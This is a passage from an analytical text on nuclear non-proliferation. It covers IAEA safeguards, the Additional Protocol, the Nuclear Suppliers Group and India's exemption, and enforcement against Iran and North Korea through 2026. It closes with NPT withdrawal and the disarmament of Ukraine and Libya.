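Non-nuclear-weapon states already report on themselves in far more detail than anyone proposed for the five nuclear-weapon states in 2026. The IAEA checks those reports, and a separate group of exporting governments decides what nuclear technology the non-nuclear-weapon states may buy.

### From a declaration to a conclusion

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard type for non-nuclear-weapon states, a government lists all its nuclear material pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. Inspectors verify the list, and the government then reports every change. At each plant, the opening stock plus receipts minus shipments should equal the closing stock. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40, it should have 110. If the measured stock is only 109.5, the missing half kilogram could be a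 measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft.

The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235. In a letter to Iran in July 2025, the IAEA (2025) said it aimed to detect the loss of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. Accounting alone cannot meet such goals at the largest plants. A reprocessing plant the size of the one Japan has built at Rokkasho would separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a 1 per cent measurement error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

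Inspectors therefore also use cameras, and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container since their last visit. In 2023, according to an IAEA summary, they made 3,136 verification visits and spent 14,302 days in the field, including travel and rest. That is an average of about 39 inspectors in the field worldwide each day. The American advisers of 1946 had expected to need 300 for a single enrichment plant. Much of the difference is due to equipment. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals in 2025.

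IAEA analysts in Vienna compare each state's reports with inspectors' findings, satellite images, published information and tips from other governments. For 2024 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements. For another 92, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. It drew no conclusion for the remaining 15, which have few or no nuclear activities and still use an old form of agreement that suspends most inspection.

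Inspectors spend more time on some states than on others. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that analysts estimate how long a state would need to obtain a significant quantity by each possible route. Routes that would take two years or less, or that use the most sensitive material, get the most attention. A country with enrichment plants can therefore expect more inspection than one with a single research reactor. This seems fair because the test is technical, not political. But the IAEA has so far applied its revised method only to non-nuclear-weapon states.

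### What the five choose to open

| | Non-nuclear-weapon states | The five nuclear-weapon states | India, Israel and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors may check | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Facilities that the IAEA selects from a list the state offers | Only the plants and material named in an agreement |
| Duty to accept inspection | Yes, under the NPT | None; each made a voluntary offer | None under the NPT; usually a supplier's condition |
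| May the state take material back for weapons? | No | Generally yes, under the terms of its offer | Not the material under the agreement |

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards at a total of ten selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states, according to a summary by Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA. The IAEA carried out verification at more than 1,380 facilities and other locations that year.

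There is a practical case for inspecting so few facilities. Checking that France has not diverted plutonium to weapons achieves little if France may lawfully make them, and the IAEA has better uses for its inspectors. But the United States and Britain first offered to accept inspection in 1967 largely to reassure West Germany and Japan that it would not put their nuclear companies at a disadvantage. Inspecting ten facilities does very little to equalise that burden. Broader inspection in the five nuclear-weapon states would also give the IAEA practice for verifying a ban on producing fissile material, if governments ever agree on one.

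### The bill and the Board

Safeguards took roughly €150 million a year from the IAEA's regular budget in the early 2020s, about two fifths of the total. Member states pay for inspection through compulsory dues, while the main fund for sharing peaceful technology relies on voluntary contributions. Iran's Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna (2026) was therefore largely right to complain that technical help for developing countries depends on voluntary contributions. It overstated the share spent on safeguards, which it described as most of the regular budget.

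The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. Each year the outgoing Board gives 13 of the seats to the states most advanced in nuclear technology, both worldwide and within each region. All IAEA members elect the other 22 for two-year terms. Most decisions need a simple majority and no member has a veto, so if all 35 vote, the 13 need five more votes to win. This gives weaker states more say than they have in the Security Council.

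The reserved seats go to states on the basis of technical capacity, however they acquired it. The five nuclear-weapon states always have one, and in practice India does too. In September 2005 India voted with the majority of the Board to find Iran in breach of a type of agreement that India has always refused to sign. In 1999 IAEA members approved an enlargement of the Board to 43 seats, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect.

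### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad, where they found the declared fuel in order. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The IAEA already had the legal authority to check whether a state's declaration was complete, but it had few means of doing so, and in practice its inspectors had looked only at places the state had declared.

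In 1997 the Board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, which a state may add to its existing agreement. A state that does so also reports on its uranium mines, nuclear research, exports and factories that make parts for centrifuges. Inspectors may visit more places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site, and can wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium or plutonium. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) acknowledges that without these powers the agency cannot give credible assurance that a country has no hidden nuclear activities. If a state passes this fuller check, the IAEA can usually inspect its declared plants less often.

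By June 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force and 47 with safeguards agreements did not. Brazil is the most prominent of those that have refused. Its 2008 defence strategy rejected any further NPT restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made more progress on disarmament. Brazil also refuses because it wants to protect the design of its centrifuges, which it hid behind panels during a dispute with inspectors in 2004, and because it is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. It also points out that Brazilian and Argentine inspectors have checked each other's countries since the early 1990s, through a joint agency that works with the IAEA. Egypt has refused because Israel remains outside the treaty.

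The European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS, describes a comprehensive safeguards agreement together with an Additional Protocol as the current standard of verification under the NPT. States that have refused the protocol can fairly reply that they never agreed to that standard, and that the nuclear-weapon states have protocols that exempt their military activities. But Iraq showed that the older system could miss an entire bomb programme, and a refusing state's neighbours are the most likely to suffer if inspectors miss another. Brazil would have a stronger case if it offered its neighbours the same access through a different agreement. Its arrangement with Argentina provides this access to known plants but is less suited to finding secret ones.

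### A club of sellers

Soon after India's 1974 test, seven supplier countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and West Germany, began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. They published their first guidelines in 1978, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) now has 48 members. Its members decide by consensus and apply the guidelines through their own export laws rather than under a treaty.

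The guidelines became stricter after each failure. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the members agreed to supply reactors and fuel only to states that accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, and drew up a second list for equipment with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses. In 2011 they tightened the conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Buyers of this technology normally need an Additional Protocol, though the members accepted the arrangement between Brazil and Argentina as an alternative.

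Countries that only buy nuclear technology have no vote on the export rules. Many non-aligned states regard the restrictions as a breach of Article IV of the NPT, which promises the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. The sellers reply that no state is obliged to sell a particular machine to a particular customer, and that Articles I and III require them to be careful. A. Q. Khan's purchases in Europe are good evidence that loose export rules are dangerous, but they are not a reason for sellers to write the rules alone, particularly when some sellers compete commercially with the countries they refuse. American controls on AI chips raise a similar question. The suppliers' group has expanded to include Argentina, Brazil, Kazakhstan, Mexico and South Africa, but a new member needs the consent of every existing one.

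### The exemption for India

The 1992 rule shut India out of most nuclear trade. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would try to reopen that trade. On 6 September 2008 the NSG, which then had 45 members, exempted India from the requirement to accept inspection of all its nuclear activities. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to object. They gave way under heavy American pressure after India repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons.

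India could now buy reactors and uranium abroad while keeping its bombs. It agreed to permanent inspection of 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction. The other eight remained exempt, as did its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. India also decides for itself whether any future reactor is civil or military. It accepted a narrow version of the Additional Protocol and promised to support talks on a ban on producing fissile material, but it did not have to stop production in the meantime.

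Supporters argued that India would never disarm, so inspecting 14 reactors was better than inspecting only the handful that earlier suppliers had insisted on. They added that India, unlike Khan, had not sold bomb technology to others, and that it needed electricity for a huge, poor population. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the deal. The United States also wanted India as a partner against China's growing power. This was probably the most important reason for the deal, though the least related to nuclear rules.

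Critics pointed out that Indian reactors were short of uranium. If India could import fuel for its civil reactors, it could save its own uranium for weapons. It is hard to tell how much this has mattered. India's arsenal has grown slowly, which suggests either that India made little use of the opportunity or that uranium was not what limited its weapons programme.

The more serious objection came from within the NPT. When the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, they also adopted a principle that new nuclear supply should require the buyer to accept inspection of all its nuclear activities and make a binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. They reaffirmed this in 2000. India met neither condition, yet every government that voted for the exemption was a party to the NPT. Non-aligned members complained that the suppliers had rewarded a state for staying out of the treaty.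 These members had given up the bomb partly in return for access to civil technology, and India now had that access as well as the bomb.

It also mattered that the exemption named India. Pakistan and Israel wanted criteria that any state outside the treaty could try to meet. Pakistan got no exemption, but China later built more reactors there, arguing that an agreement from before it joined the NSG in 2004 already covered them.

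India's exemption is a less tempting precedent than critics feared. India waited 34 years for it after its first test, and few countries have a market or an army large enough to make the United States seek one for them. No party has left the NPT to follow India's example. But the exemption shows that a powerful country outside the treaty can get suppliers to change their rules, while a small importer that has always kept its promises must accept the existing ones.

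### Fuel banks and shared plants

Importers would have less reason to want their own enrichment plants if they could be sure of buying fuel, but several had reason to doubt that they could. In the 1970s Iran bought an indirect stake in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and lent a billion dollars towards its plant. After its 1979 revolution, Iran received no enriched uranium from Eurodif, and it argued with France over the money until 1991. In 1978 a new American law imposed further conditions on fuel exports, including those the United States had already agreed to supply, which interrupted deliveries to Brazil and India.

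In February 2004 President Bush proposed that exporters guarantee fuel at reasonable cost to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. He also wanted the NSG to refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. This would have created another division between haves and have-nots based on a cut-off date, this time in civil industry. Countries with no plans to enrich uranium still objected to giving up the right. South Africa and Brazil also stood to lose money, because they had their own uranium and some prospect of selling it enriched.

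The fuel bank that the IAEA eventually set up does not require any state to give up enrichment. The Board approved it in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with Argentina, Brazil and South Africa among the six states that abstained. Donors gave about $150 million, a third of it from the American investor Warren Buffett. Since 2019 the bank has held about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, enough to fill one large power reactor. A state whose supply fails for reasons that are not technical or commercial can buy from the bank at the market price if it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the IAEA has no unresolved concerns about it.

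The bank is fair to importers but small. One reactor's worth of uranium would not be enough if a major supplier cut off several countries at once, and the buyer would still need a company to make the uranium into fuel rods that fit its reactor. No state is known to have used the bank. That may mean the commercial market works well enough. If so, fear of a cut-off was perhaps never the main reason states wanted enrichment plants.

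Joint ownership goes further, because it gives a state without the bomb a share in the plant. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together through a company called Urenco, which owns the plant at Almelo. A committee of the three governments has to agree unanimously on important matters such as exports of the technology, so either of the two states without nuclear weapons can block a decision. This is probably the closest any working arrangement has come to the shared plants of the 1946 plan, though on a much smaller scale and among allies.

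Khan stole Urenco's designs, so shared ownership did not keep the technology secret. Later partners have had to accept less access to it. The French and American plants that use Urenco-type centrifuges receive them as a "black box", so local operators can run the machines without learning how to make them. A plant on those terms could give importers a share of the fuel and profits without spreading the means to build a secret plant. The importers would have to accept that others keep the knowledge, and that the host could still seize the plant or refuse to ship its fuel, as Iran's experience with Eurodif suggests.

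### What inspection gives away

Besides raising problems of cost, commercial secrecy and status, inspection is a military danger for some states. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this danger helps explain why rivals seldom agree not to arm, even though both would often be better off saving the money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain it, since a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. However, the same access can show an enemy where and how to attack.

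In their model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to stop it. The first state will comply if cheating does not pay. Let s be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, d the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded, R the value of the rewards that the state would lose, G its gain from the weapon and k the cost of trying. Leaving out the model's discounting of future gains, the condition is

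[s + d(1 − s)] × R is at least sG − k.

With invented values of s = 0.1, R = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the right side is 5 and the left side is 1 + 9d, so monitoring has to catch at least 44 per cent of attempts. If the state is more skilled and s rises to 0.15, the minimum rises to 76 per cent. This minimum is the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, because inspectors must not reveal so much that the other side would rather attack than keep the agreement. If the maximum in this example were 60 per cent, the two states could make a deal in the first case but not in the second.

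Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's main example of a deal that failed for this reason. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, most often at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his security service's offices. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his resistance as proof that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without this trade-off, Iraq would have opened up fully and the 2003 war would not have happened. It is plausible that Iraq would have opened up, but doubtful that this would have prevented the war. Iraq did let inspectors into the palaces in the last months before the invasion, and the United States invaded even though they found no banned weapons.

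The trade-off is harsher for technologies whose military and civil uses are hard for outsiders to tell apart, and for those closely tied to the rest of a country's armed forces and economy. Civil and military enrichment look much alike, so inspectors have to come close. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military activity, and a visit to one reveals little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they raised no wider military worry and saw some benefit in showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb. Satellites are a harder case. American and Soviet talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in the late 1970s and again in the 1980s, partly because almost any manoeuvrable spacecraft could serve as a weapon, and inspecting one closely enough to be sure would have exposed other military secrets.

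An independent inspectorate should ease the problem, since it can report whether a state is complying and keep everything else confidential. Safeguards rules reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) forbid the IAEA from sharing what it learns, with a few exceptions. One exception lets the IAEA give its Board specific information when the agency's work requires it, and the Board includes governments that may be the inspected state's enemies.

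Weaker states bear more of this risk. The United States can exclude its military sites from inspection, and a country that learned something useful from an American civil reactor could hardly bomb the reactor without facing retaliation. Iran has neither protection. Strong states also have satellites and spies, so they can check a rival without the rival's help and pass tips to the IAEA, while most weaker states depend on the IAEA for information about their neighbours. The danger is slight for the many countries with no powerful enemy, such as Ghana or Uruguay, and inspection mainly helps them prove their good faith.

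The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reflected this trade-off. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no routine inspection of military bases. The IAEA could ask to see a suspicious site, through a procedure that could take 24 days. Critics called the lack of routine inspections at bases a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran could probably not have accepted more, because visits to the bases might have given the United States targets for a later war. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA offered to discuss inspection methods that took account of Iran's security concerns, but the two sides did not restore full access. Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna noted with grave concern in *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) that the IAEA could draw no conclusion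 for 2025 about the material Iran had earlier declared at key plants, including its highly enriched uranium.

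## Who is punished, who is protected and who may leave

IAEA inspectors can report that they have lost track of Iran's uranium, but they cannot make Iran show it to them. Governments decide whether to punish a state that breaks its safeguards agreement, and the process has four steps:

1. The IAEA's director general reports to the Board of Governors that a state has not met its obligations.
2. The Board votes on whether this amounts to non-compliance and calls on the state to put it right.
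3. The Board reports the state to the UN Security Council. The IAEA's statute says it "shall" do so, but the Board treats this as a separate decision and sometimes waits. In Iran's latest case it waited 15 months.
4. The Council can demand compliance, impose sanctions that bind every UN member, or authorise force. This takes nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.

The IAEA has few penalties of its own. It can cut off technical help or suspend a state's membership rights, which would hardly worry a government close to building a bomb.

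The Board has never specified how serious a breach must be to count as non-compliance. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, and had once separated a little plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea non-compliant. The next year it found Iran non-compliant. The Board had good reasons to treat the two countries differently, since South Korea had disclosed the experiments itself and Iran had hidden a far larger programme for 18 years. But without a written standard, nobody can show that South Korea's alliance with the United States made no difference.

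### Friends on the Council

After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had no protector among the permanent members. The Council ordered it to give up its banned weapons and kept it under sanctions for 12 more years.

North Korea had China as a protector on the UN Security Council. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Council in February 2003, but the Council passed no resolution on the country for more than three years. In July 2006 the Council condemned North Korea's launch of several missiles and told states to block missile-related trade with it. The Council imposed wider sanctions after North Korea's nuclear test that October. China and Russia voted for the sanctions, which by the end of 2017 covered most of North Korea's exports, including coal, seafood and textiles. In 2022 both countries vetoed a further round. In 2024 Russia, which was by then buying North Korean ammunition for its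 war in Ukraine, also vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The sanctions remain in force because the United States, Britain or France could veto any attempt to lift them.

In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared nuclear reactor. The IAEA Board reported Syria to the UN Security Council in 2011 over Russian and Chinese opposition, but the Council took no action.

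Israel cannot break the NPT because it never joined. In 1981, after Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor in Iraq that was under safeguards, all the members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack and called on Israel to open its own nuclear plants to inspectors. Israel refused, and the Council never followed up. American protection makes a penalty against Israel very unlikely, and the five permanent members can veto any penalty against themselves.

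The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way round the veto in the UN Security Council, called snapback. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China had agreed in advance to a rule under which their own vetoes could not protect Iran. Snapback worked only because there were already sanctions to restore, and it was due to expire after ten years.

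### Iran and the deal of 2015

An exile group exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, and when Iran refused to stop enriching, the Council passed a series of sanctions resolutions.

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, reduced its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and promised not to enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent for 15 years. In return the others lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions. Unlike the NPT, the deal specified what a state without the bomb would gain and at what stage.

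President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. American sanctions returned, and European companies left Iran for fear of them. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then exceeded them step by step. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent and cut back inspections. The United States faced no penalty for leaving, while Iran lost most of what it had bargained for and had no way to get it back. This gives other states a reason to doubt any American promise meant to last longer than one presidency, though it does not excuse Iran's enrichment to 60 per cent, which had no convincing civil purpose.

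Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China say the snapback was invalid and refuse to apply the sanctions.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). On the same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. In 12 days of bombing, the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

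Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA later that month. It complained that the agency had not condemned the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The Week's *Iran's dangerous stalemate* (2025) reports that the two sides agreed in September on a way for inspectors to return, but that Iran dropped the agreement in November, hours after the IAEA demanded a full account of Iran's uranium.

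A second, larger war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that nuclear facilities were again among the targets. After a ceasefire in April, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 18 June that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement on the nuclear programme and sanctions. Vice-President J. D. Vance announced that Iran had agreed to let inspectors back in, according to The Straits Times' *Vance hails 'good foundation' for Iran deal after direct talks* (2026). The 60 days ended in August without a deal. In early September American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers, and Iran struck American targets in Jordan.

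On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger opposed the resolution, and eight states abstained. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Council action is unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. The Council met to discuss the issue on 27 October, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for access without further delay.

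### What inspectors can still see

Inspectors visited only one Iranian site in the quarter before the Board's November meeting, the undamaged power reactor at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). They do not know what has happened at the bombed plants. They also cannot say where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to a confidential IAEA document reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

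The biggest gap in outside knowledge is Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that before the June 2025 attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. If all of it were at 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven of the IAEA's significant quantities of 25 kilograms. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms of this uranium remain at one site, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026), but it has not been able to check. The attacks damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, and they also ended most outside knowledge of the uranium it had already enriched.

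Each side blames the other for this. Iran says that it has never sought nuclear weapons and that the attacks caused any non-compliance. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argues that safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible" and that accusing Iran blames the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian has offered inspections as part of a wider agreement. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that safeguards are mandatory and that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. Grossi says Iran is legally obliged to allow access, though he also said in June 2025 that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities.

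Israel has held since 1981 that it may use force to keep an enemy from getting the bomb. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in June 2025 that Iran could have a weapon within a year, perhaps within months. Grossi said a few days later that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen. A stock of enriched uranium is hard to describe as either. Israel can answer that it and Iran had exchanged missile strikes in 2024, and that a country of its size could not risk waiting for proof.

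Iran is wrong to blame the whole problem on the attacks, since the 2025 finding came before them and concerned much older events. Its refusal to allow access since then is easier to understand. The United States bombed the sites in question and then proposed the resolution demanding access to them, and Iran has to assume that information about surviving uranium could guide another attack. The rules make no allowance for that risk. They also led to the odd result that Israel, which allows no inspection of its reactor at Dimona, bombed Iranian plants that inspectors had been visiting.

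It is not clear that bombing works, either. Several historians think that Israel's 1981 attack pushed Saddam Hussein into the much larger secret programme that inspectors discovered ten years later. By contrast, the attack on Syria seems to have ended Syria's programme.

Diplomacy had not quite stopped by December 2026. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) described renewed contacts in early November. According to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said on 5 December that talks could resume if Washington was serious, and that the June memorandum was still a basis for them. The same day, a naval commander vowed to break the American blockade.

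### Leaving on three months' notice

Iran could also leave the NPT. Article X requires a departing state to notify the other parties and the Security Council three months in advance and to name the extraordinary events that have endangered its supreme interests. The events must relate to the treaty's subject, but the state alone decides whether they are serious enough.

North Korea is the only state that has tried to withdraw from the treaty. On 10 January 2003, less than two weeks after expelling the inspectors, it announced that it was reviving the notice it had suspended in 1993 with one day left to run, and that it would be out the next day. Flatoff (2026), in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, calls this illegal for lack of proper notice. That is probably right, since Article X has no provision for pausing a notice for ten years. But proper notice would only have delayed the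 exit until April, and the Security Council did nothing in that time. The other parties have never formally decided whether North Korea left, and the usual count of 191 parties still includes it.

Iranian politicians have threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) several times since 2004, according to FDD (2026), a hawkish American think tank. A member of parliament introduced a withdrawal bill on 28 March 2026, a month into the war. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports that lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to the board in September. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said that month that Iran had made no decision and still observed the late Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's religious decree against the bomb, but added that "we do not know what will happen in the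 future", according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). On 1 November he suggested that Iran might leave if the fighting resumed, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026).

By 23 November parliament had registered several such bills and was waiting for the leadership to decide. Ebrahim Azizi, head of its national security committee, said parliament could act urgently after that decision, the Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported. The Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, could still veto a bill. For now the bills look mainly like a way to bargain. Actually withdrawing would give up that leverage and might provoke the attack Iran wants to avoid.

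The right to leave, under Article X, matters most to a state that finds the bargain now works against it, because such a state can neither enforce the five nuclear-weapon states' promise to disarm nor change the treaty without their consent. Without Article X, a non-nuclear-weapon state would be bound by its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, whatever the others did. The clause probably made it easier for governments to sign. Iran arguably has the strongest case for citing the "extraordinary events" that Article X requires, because a nuclear-weapon state bombed its safeguarded plants.

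But a member can lawfully build enrichment plants, accumulate uranium under inspection and then give notice of withdrawal, with most of the work towards a bomb already done. Its safeguards agreement lapses when it leaves. Its neighbours are the most exposed, since they gave up their own weapons partly because it had. The Iran scholar Sina Azodi points out in ExchangeMonitor's *Iran NPT exit could spur regional proliferation, scholar warns* (2026) that leaving would not necessarily mean Iran had decided to build a bomb. Saudi Arabia or Turkey might still act before knowing whether it had.

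In 2009 the Security Council proposed a compromise, affirming that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving the treaty and encouraging suppliers to reserve the right to take back what they had sold. This seems fair, because a state that ends a bargain should not keep what it received under it. But many non-aligned states have resisted tighter rules on withdrawal, since they would be accepting another duty and getting nothing in return.

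The compromise would also have achieved little in the two cases that matter most. North Korea built its plutonium reactor itself and never received the promised power reactors. Iran would have to return Russian equipment from Bushehr, but its centrifuges came from designs it bought on A. Q. Khan's black market. Membership mostly gave Iran time and a legal right to enrich uranium in the open, neither of which a supplier can take back.

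### Are states that disarm attacked?

After NATO began bombing Libya in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the West had coaxed Libya into disarming so that it could attack. Many Ukrainians and Iranians have since drawn the similar lesson that having the bomb keeps a state safe and giving it up leads to attack.

| State | Nuclear position | What the Security Council did | Attacks by other states |
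|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Secret programme until 1991, no bomb | Ordered disarmament and kept up sanctions until 2003 | Israel, 1981; American-led coalitions, 1991 and 2003 |
| Libya | Gave up an early programme in 2003 | Welcomed this in 2004; authorised force to protect civilians in 2011 | NATO and partners, 2011 |
| North Korea | Announced exit in 2003, tested in 2006 | Sanctions from 2006, none new since 2017 | None since the Korean War |
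| Iran | Enriched to 60 per cent, no known bomb | Sanctions from 2006, lifted in 2016, restored in 2025 | Israel and the United States, 2025 and 2026 |
| Israel | Never joined, armed since about the late 1960s | Asked it in 1981 to accept inspection; no penalty | Egypt and Syria, 1973; Iraq, 1991; Iran, 2024 to 2026 |
| Ukraine | Gave up Soviet weapons by 1996 | Russia vetoed resolutions against its invasion | Russia, 2014 and 2022 |

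Libya fits the lesson only in part. In 2004 American aircraft took its centrifuge parts and bomb designs to Tennessee, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions. In 2011 an uprising began, and the UN Security Council authorised air strikes to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's army. Russia and China abstained, and later complained that NATO had used the mandate to overthrow him. A Libyan bomb would probably have kept NATO away. But Libya could not get its enrichment equipment to work, so it probably would not have had a bomb by then, and a bomb would have been of little use against the rebels.

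Iraq had also disarmed before the invasion of 2003, though it obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed this. Iran had not disarmed when Israel attacked it in 2025, but it had kept to the deal's limits until after the United States withdrew. It is hard to convince Iranians that complying made them safer.

Plenty of evidence contradicts the lesson. South Africa dismantled its six bombs, and nobody attacked it. Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up Soviet weapons on the same terms as Ukraine, and Russia has not invaded either of them. Having the bomb does not prevent all attacks either. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukrainian troops entered Russia in 2024. In May 2025 India struck sites that housed parts of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls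 at Last Hurdle* (2026).

A narrower version of the lesson is more accurate. No foreign army has overthrown the government of a nuclear-armed state. Governments that fear exactly that, as North Korea's does, have a rational reason to want the bomb. But the most dangerous position seems to be on the way to one, as Iraq, Syria and Iran all discovered. North Korea got through that stage with thousands of guns in range of Seoul and a treaty with China, and few other governments have anything comparable. (The comparison is also slightly unfair to disarmament, because countries with dangerous enemies are more likely to start a bomb programme and more likely to be attacked anyway.)

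### What Ukraine could have kept

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its soil, with 176 missiles and some 44 bombers to carry them. On paper, this was the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. The shorter-range weapons had all gone to Russia by May 1992.

Ukraine could not have immediately used the nuclear weapons on its territory, because Moscow held the launch codes. The missiles were built to hit the United States and were poorly suited to nearby targets in Russia. The warheads needed regular maintenance and replacement parts from Russian factories, and Ukraine had no plants to make fissile material or warheads of its own. Its economy was collapsing, and the country depended on Russia for gas and reactor fuel.

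The warheads did, however, give Ukraine fissile material, which most would-be nuclear powers lack. Ukraine also had a large missile factory in Dnipro and many capable physicists. With a few years and a lot of money, its engineers could probably have bypassed the locks or built a small number of new weapons from the old ones. Russia might have tried to stop them by force, and the United States would have cut off aid that Ukraine badly needed. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a deterrent anyway, because it could not otherwise defend itself against Russia. Russia's later invasion of Ukraine supports his argument, though he had to assume that Ukraine would survive the dangerous years before it had a working deterrent.

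Ukraine gave up the chance to have a nuclear deterrent. Pursuing it would have been costly and risky, but the chance still had some value. In return Ukraine received reactor fuel, relief from debts to Russia, American aid and the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994. In the memorandum Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to ask the Security Council to act if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. The Americans insisted on the word "assurances" rather than "guarantees", which might have implied a duty to fight.

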